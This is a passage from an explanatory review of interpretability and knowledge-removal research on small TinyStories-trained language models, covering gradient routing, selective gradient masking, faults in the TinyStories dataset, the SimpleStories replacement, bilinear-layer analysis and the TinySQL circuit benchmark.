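To test the formulas, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with attention but no MLPs on TinyStories, using only the 3,000 most common words. Each word had its own dimension in the model's vectors, so the researchers could read the weights as tables of word pairs. They compared these with the predicted tables by cosine similarity. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.998 in 100 passes through the data. At 0.05, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

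This match is striking, but the model had learned very little. At the higher learning rate, its loss fell from 8.00 nats, equivalent to guessing at random among 3,000 words, to 5.35, which means the correct word typically got a probability of about half a per cent. The theorem's guarantee also covers only the first five steps for a model of this depth, with 200-token sequences and the lower learning rate. Beyond those steps, the evidence for the formulas comes from the measured similarities.

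Im and colleagues then examined Pythia-1.4B, an open 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies saved throughout training. It has MLPs and several attention heads per layer, so its weights don't translate directly into word pairs. They instead fed in each token alone, recorded its vector at every layer, and compared the similarities between tokens with those predicted from 100,000 samples of web text. Early in training, the vectors strongly matched the prediction in every layer, and the attention weights strongly matched it in every layer but the first. The model then gradually moved away from these simple associations, starting in the earlier layers. This is good evidence that the leading terms describe a realistic model early in training, though not what it eventually learns.

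### Choosing where knowledge goes

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train a model so that a chosen kind of knowledge collects in one part of it, which can then be deleted. The researchers hope to remove dangerous knowledge, such as information useful for making biological weapons. Existing methods try to make a model forget after it has been trained, but a little further training often brings the knowledge back.

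For their first language-model test of deletion, they used the 28-million-parameter TinyStories architecture and 400,000 stories from a variant of the dataset. The knowledge to remove was anything about trees. Stories containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or their plurals made up 20 per cent of the data. The method has three steps:

1. Expand: add 64 MLP neurons to each of the first five layers.
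2. Route: train on all the stories, but on words typical of tree stories, weaken or even reverse the updates to the original parts of those layers. The new neurons learn as usual. The word "tree" gets the strongest treatment, "bird" a milder one, and "the" none.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train very briefly on 64 stories without trees to repair the damage.

As a control, the researchers trained a model with the same extra neurons but no routing. Deleting the neurons made almost no difference to this model, so routing must be why the routed model lost the knowledge. To test whether the knowledge would return, they retrained each model on 64 tree stories and recorded its lowest loss on other tree stories.

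The obvious alternative is to filter the tree stories out before training. When every tree story was labelled, filtering held up best to retraining. When some were unlabelled, filtering left those in the training data, and routing removed more knowledge than filtering did, both before and after retraining. The likely reason is what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the new neurons have learned about trees, they also help with unlabelled tree stories, so the rest of the model has less need to learn the same thing. Results from a rival method support this explanation. It kept the part for tree stories switched off on unlabelled ones, so that part couldn't learn from them, and the method failed when labels were missing.

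Routing also damages the rest of the model. In a sample story about a girl called Lily, a routed model wrote that "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", where the missing word is presumably "tree". But the story also contains the phrase "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They translated TinyStories into Spanish, trained a 64-million-parameter model on both languages, and tried to remove the Spanish. They set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer, and trained the model as follows:

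| Training text | Part set aside for Spanish | Rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Spanish | learns | stays as it is |
| Labelled English | switched off | learns |
| Unlabelled text in either language | learns | learns |

After training, they set the weights in the Spanish part to zero. To measure how much unlabelled Spanish had reached the rest of the model, they calculated its leakage:

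leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) ÷ (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but retained only as much as an ordinary model learns from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent unlabelled. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

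Shilov and colleagues also checked for absorption directly. They gave a trained model Spanish text with the masking turned off, and the largest updates, relative to the size of the weights, were in the Spanish part of the model. The method made the model's English somewhat worse. When 1 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, its English was about as good as that of a model trained on filtered data 80 per cent of the way through training.

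Spanish is fairly easy to remove because many of its words never appear in the English stories. In a harder test, the researchers tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removes only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removes medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their model was worse at biology than either filtered model. In the related sciences, it was as good as an ordinary model trained with 38 per cent less computation, compared with 7 per cent less for the weak filter and 67 per cent less for the strict one. On general topics, it matched an ordinary model trained with about 5 per cent less computation, whereas filtering slightly improved the model by leaving more training time for those topics.

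Shilov and colleagues then retrained the models on biology until each matched an ordinary model. This took 350 steps after selective masking, 350 after strict filtering and 325 after weak filtering, but only 50 after RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of unwanted text. By this measure, restoring knowledge removed by selective masking is about as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. But these tests measure only how well a model predicts text, and the researchers say their models are too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

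## What is wrong with the dataset, and do the findings hold for other models?

Most of the experiments described so far use the same two million stories, so a fault in the stories can be mistaken for a finding about models. Even if the stories had no faults, results from small models trained on them may not apply to larger models trained on ordinary text.

### Faults in the stories

In 2025, Finke and colleagues counted the most common phrases in a tenth of the dataset. They found "once upon a time" in 59 per cent of the stories, "there was a little" in 28 per cent and "a little girl named" in 17 per cent. The random words in Eldan and Li's prompts evidently varied the plots much more than the openings.

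The sentence structure is repetitive too. Finke and colleagues tagged each word with its part of speech and listed the 100 most common sequences of six tags. One of these fits "a little girl named Lily." (the full stop counts as a tag). They report that every story in TinyStories contained at least one of the sequences, compared with 89 per cent of stories in SimpleStories, the dataset they made as a replacement. The 100 per cent figure looks too high, because their breakdown shows the "little girl named Lily" pattern alone in every story. The number of common sequences per word is probably a safer measure, and works out at about one every 38 words in TinyStories and one every 63 in SimpleStories.

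TinyStories also has duplicate stories, strings of stray characters that probably come from an encoding error, and some graphic violence. It has no labels for topic or style, so researchers can't easily pick out one kind of story to train or test on. *Introducing SimpleStories* (Finke, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) also reports incoherent plots and misspelled words. The misspellings matter for the typo experiment by Suresh and colleagues, who chose TinyStories because they expected it to contain no typos. Their model had probably seen some in training, but a few misspelled words are unlikely to explain their result, since they put typos in as many as all the words of the input.

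### SimpleStories

SimpleStories has about two million stories in English and two million in Japanese, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt sets a theme, a topic, a writing style and a narrative feature. Half the prompts also specify a point of grammar, and a third specify a type of narrator. For example, one prompt is for 12 stories about responsibility that involve secret societies, in a lyric style, with an inner monologue. Some themes, such as betrayal, cooperation and long-term thinking, are there for AI alignment researchers.

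The prompt also specifies how the story should begin, for example with a noun that starts with "p", which rules out most stock openings. The most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories is "took a deep breath", which occurs in 7.5 per cent of stories. Its stories average 225 words, compared with 175 in TinyStories, and are about half a school grade harder to read. When GPT-4o-mini compared sets of four stories from each dataset, it rated SimpleStories as much more varied, and its ratings for simplicity did not differ significantly.

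The prompt settings also serve as labels, but some are more reliable than others. Given a story and the list of options, GPT-4o-mini identified the right topic 49 per cent of the time (guessing would get about 2 per cent) and the right style only 14.5 per cent (guessing would get about 4 per cent). Some of the mistakes are understandable, because the list of topics includes both "hidden treasures" and "treasure hunts".

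Finke and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations. In every SimpleStories model but the smallest, the probes predicted the labels better than GPT-4o-mini did from the text. A probe can succeed by picking up on the words themselves, but probes on a model with random weights reached only about 40 per cent of the trained model's accuracy, so most of the probes' success depends on what the model has learned. Running this test on TinyStories would require labelling the stories first.

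### Better stories or a better tokenizer?

The five SimpleStories models have between 1.25 and 35 million parameters, including embeddings, and each takes at most 12 hours to train on one GPU. Finke and colleagues compared them with TinyStories-33M, which has 68 million parameters when embeddings are included. A GPT-based judge read 200 stories from each model and gave them scores out of 100 for originality, coherence, grammar and quality. The SimpleStories models generally scored higher, though TinyStories-33M nearly matched the best of them in grammar.

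The models in this comparison differ in several ways. The SimpleStories models have a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, built from the stories and from common word parts such as "un" and "ing", while TinyStories-33M uses GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. To measure the effect of the vocabulary, Finke and colleagues retrained the largest SimpleStories model with GPT-2's tokenizer. The version with the 4,096-token vocabulary scored 26.7 points higher in coherence and 27.5 higher in quality, despite having 30 million fewer parameters.

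None of those points can be due to better stories, because both versions were trained on the same stories. Architecture also played a part, since TinyStories-33M became more original and coherent when the researchers rebuilt it with the newer Llama design. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train a TinyStories model with a tokenizer made for TinyStories, which would be needed to find out what the stories contribute. The gain from better stories is therefore unknown and could be small. The judge may also be biased toward the style of SimpleStories, which a GPT model wrote.

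SimpleStories is more varied than TinyStories and has labels, which is the stronger reason to switch datasets. Finke and colleagues recommend it over TinyStories for training and analysing small models.

### From faulty stories to faulty weights

The faults also affect what models learn. Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on each dataset, using bilinear layers in place of ordinary MLPs. A bilinear layer multiplies its input by two matrices and multiplies the two results element by element. Each output is therefore a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, and researchers can read the weight of every pair without running any text through the model.

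If attention is ignored, the weights reduce to a table of about 10 million links, each showing how strongly one token promotes another. Most links are weak, so Finke and colleagues looked at the 10,000 biggest outliers. In both models, many of these join the pieces of a split word, such as "prov" and "ided". The strongest link in the TinyStories model runs from the start of the text to "once", and the link from "once" to "upon" ranks 70th. Stray characters make up roughly 6 to 10 per cent of the outlying links. In the SimpleStories model, the strongest link joins "anx" to "iety".

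The TinyStories model's prediction of "once" at the start fits its training data, but a researcher would spend much of the analysis on one stock opening and a set of encoding errors. However, the table leaves out everything attention does, so it can't show how far the same faults affect the rest of the model.

### Do results carry over to larger models?

Trying a method on TinyStories first is sensible if the method analyses a finished model, but not if it improves with size. A failed analysis takes little compute and is informative, because a technique that can't explain how a five-layer model predicts "eat" after "hungry" is unlikely to explain a model with a thousand times as many parameters. With selective gradient masking, however, less of the unwanted Spanish leaked into the rest of the model as Shilov and colleagues moved from 8 to 64 million parameters, so a trial on the smallest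 model alone would have made the method look worse than it is.

Success on TinyStories is harder to interpret because the stories leave so much out. Korznikov and colleagues describe the neurons of their Sparse Transformer as covering surface grammar, characters' states and storytelling conventions. The model can't handle abstract reasoning, knowledge of the world or long-range connections. Ferrao and colleagues expect TinyStories models to have simple circuits, such as one that completes "Tom and Lily had a ball. Tom gave it to" with "Lily", but not very intricate ones. A method that works well on these models could still fail to find a stored fact or follow a long chain of reasoning in other models.

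The best evidence comes from studies that use the same method on TinyStories and on other text. The earlier checks on Gemma, Llama, Pythia and Wikipedia text all broadly agreed with the TinyStories results. But most of those models were small, and Shilov and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, not direct evidence about models with billions of parameters.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, give a more exact comparison. They took features from SAEs and asked how much of a bilinear layer's weights each feature needs. For one feature, the weights of all the input pairs form a matrix Q, and the layer's output for an input x can be rewritten as a sum of squares:

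xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each v is a direction in the input, and λ is its weight. If one or two weights are much larger than the rest, a researcher needs to understand only their directions.

A feature in their six-layer TinyStories model illustrates this. It is active on words such as "not" and "never", and it promotes words such as "good" and "safe". It needs both a negation and a context that favours words like "bad", as when a story says that a wolf is not nice. The feature depends mainly on two directions, with weights of 0.62 and −0.66. The context alone activates both about equally, so they cancel out. With a negation as well, the positive direction outweighs the negative one.

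Pearce and colleagues picked that example by hand, but they also measured many features in this model and in two models of 12 and 16 layers trained on web text. With one direction per feature, the approximation had an average correlation of around 0.65 with the feature's real activation, and with two directions, most features were above 0.75. These figures cover only inputs on which the feature is active, and the fit is generally worse on other inputs. On the active inputs, the simple structure found in the TinyStories model also appeared in the models trained on web text. However, all three models had bilinear layers, so the result doesn't show that the weights of an ordinary MLP are as easy to interpret.

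Together, these studies probably make transfer look more reliable than it is, because researchers have less reason to publish a method that works only on TinyStories.

### A harder task with known answers

Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), in *TinySQL*, took a different approach to the gap between toy tasks and large models. They kept the small model but gave it a task with more structure than a story. The model receives a request in English and a description of a database table, and has to write the matching query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each request has one right answer, and the tasks come in five levels:

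| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selecting columns | Show the salary from the employees table |
| 2 | Sorting | List salaries from highest to lowest |
| 3 | Counting, averaging and grouping | Count the employees in each department |
| 4 | Filtering | Find entries where a column contains "z" |
| 5 | Joining two tables | Match two tables by user ID |

In the basic version of levels 1 to 3, the request uses the exact names in the table. When the researchers changed names in either the request or the table description, they found that the small model took a shortcut by copying the table's name from the description and the column names from the request. So they made versions with synonyms, in which "earnings" might refer to a column called "salary", and used these for most of their analysis.

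Their smallest model is a TinyStories model with further training on SQL. They call it TinyStories-33M but describe it as having two layers and 16 attention heads per layer, so it is probably not the four-layer model that Finke and colleagues tested. After that training, its SQL score rose from 2 per cent to between 63 and 93 per cent, depending on the level, and its storytelling score fell from 95 per cent to between 85 and 92. The two larger models are Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B.

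Harrasse and colleagues looked for the attention heads behind each skill in two ways. The first, edge attribution patching, compares the model's activations on a normal prompt and on one with a detail changed. It estimates how much each connection between components matters:

effect ≈ (activation on the changed prompt − activation on the normal prompt) × gradient

The gradient measures how sensitive the model's answer is to that connection. The researchers kept the connections that consistently ranked in the top ten and noted which heads they involved. For the second method, they trained SAEs on the model's activations, found the features that mattered most to the answer, and traced them back to heads. The table shows how much the two methods agreed on heads in the small model's first layer, and how much randomly chosen heads overlapped with those found by edge attribution.

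| Model trained on | Tested on | SAE overlap | Random overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Level 1 | 87.5% | 52.6% |
| Level 3 | Level 1 | 70% | 74.9% |
| Level 3 | Level 2 | 70% | 54.8% |
| Level 3 | Level 3 | 50% | 36.2% |

The methods agreed more than expected by chance in three of the four cases. In the fourth, edge attribution had selected 12 of the layer's 16 heads, so a random choice would overlap by about 75 per cent on average. Agreement on circuits this large is therefore not very informative.

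The heads selected by edge attribution kept 75 to 98 per cent of the accuracy in the small model, but only 5 to 10 per cent in the larger models, Qwen and Llama. The most important connections in the larger models often ran through MLPs, so the method selected few heads. Keeping every layer that contained an important head raised Qwen's figure to 72 per cent, but the resulting circuits explain very little because they include most of each model, with 14 of 24 layers in Qwen and 14 of 16 in Llama.

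The SAE method's circuit also used a larger share of the larger model, with 70 per cent of Qwen's components at level 1 compared with 43 per cent of the small model's. Size may not be the only cause, because Qwen and Llama were also trained very differently from a model that learned from children's stories. Still, anyone who had tested edge attribution only on the TinyStories model would have expected it to work much better on Qwen and Llama than it did.
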